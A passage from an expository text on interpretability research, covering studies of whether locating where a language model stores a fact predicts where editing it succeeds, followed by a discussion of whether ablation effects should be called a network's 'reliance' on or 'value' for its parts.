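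If a score shows where a network stores a fact, then editing the network there should be a good way to change the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. They located each fact with the noise-and-restore method described earlier, restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at a time.

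They then replaced the fact with a false one, such as that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. They did this with ROME, a method that changes the weights of one MLP layer, and measured its success as

rewrite score = (new probability − old probability) / (1 − old probability)

where both probabilities are for the false answer. A score of 1 means that the edited model is certain of it.

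Facts were no easier to edit in the layers where they seemed to be stored. The correlation between localisation scores and editing success was close to zero in most layers, and was −0.13 in layer 6, which ROME edits by default in this model. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the localisation scores raised this only to 94.8%.

ROME may have worked too well for a fair test, since its average score was above 96% in every tested layer except the last. Hase and colleagues therefore tried other editing methods and goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. This left much more to explain than before, but localisation scores still added at most 3.2 percentage points. They reached the same conclusion when they located facts by zeroing activity.

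Hase and colleagues defend localisation against the obvious criticism by arguing that the two experiments answer different questions. Localisation shows where a model carries a fact on the way to its answer, while editing shows where a change can alter that answer. A change in one layer may override information from several others. On this view, the localisation results can be correct, but a successful edit is not evidence for them.

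In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tried to make a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful by changing the outputs of 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. With a simple intervention, heads selected for carrying information about truth worked much better than random heads. When they optimised the intervention, random heads often worked just as well as the selected ones, and so did five of the 24 heads they tested individually.

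Localisation sometimes predicts editing success better. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied LLaDA and Dream, two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The correlation between localisation and editing success across layers was 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) found that the localisation method matters. Edits were more robust when they targeted the components that look up a fact rather than those that turn it into an answer.

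Testing a weak intervention first may be more useful than either kind of map. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) found that localisation scores added little to predictions of where a strong intervention would have a selective effect. The response to a weak intervention at the same place was by far the best predictor.

### Does "value" add anything to "reliance"?

The argument against saying that a network "values" a subcircuit is that none of these experiments reveals a preference. Researchers, not the network, choose the task, the performance measure, the part to ablate and the replacement activation. "Reliance" describes the same results without implying a preference. The distinction matters most in the Claude audits, where a reader could easily mistake the effect of suppressing a direction for evidence of what Claude cares about.

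However, "value" doesn't have to imply a preference. A Shapley value is a share of a payoff, and an accountant can value a machine without supposing that it wants anything. This sense of the word is useful because a value can be negative. Saying that head 10.7 has negative value for name completion is clearer than saying that the model relies on it negatively.

Calling a subcircuit valuable to the network is more justified when the measure is the training loss, because training adjusted the weights to reduce that loss, so the measure is not just a researcher's choice. Similarly, we can call a heart valuable to an animal without claiming that the animal has an opinion about it.

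This argument doesn't extend to scores for name completion or misconduct, which training may not have targeted directly. The early Pythia models, for example, became better at predicting text while getting worse at choosing the right name. Even when the score is the training loss, ordinary training improves the intact network without comparing it to versions that lack a part. So "reliance" is the safer word for a single ablation effect, and "value" makes sense only when the writer also says which score it is measured by.

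Evidence that a network prefers one of its parts would have to come from choices, such as repeatedly giving up something else to protect that part, and an ablation experiment offers the network no such choice. The weight that later parts give to a signal isn't evidence of a preference either, even though it exists before anyone removes anything, because an amplifier also gives weight to its input and nobody would call that a preference.
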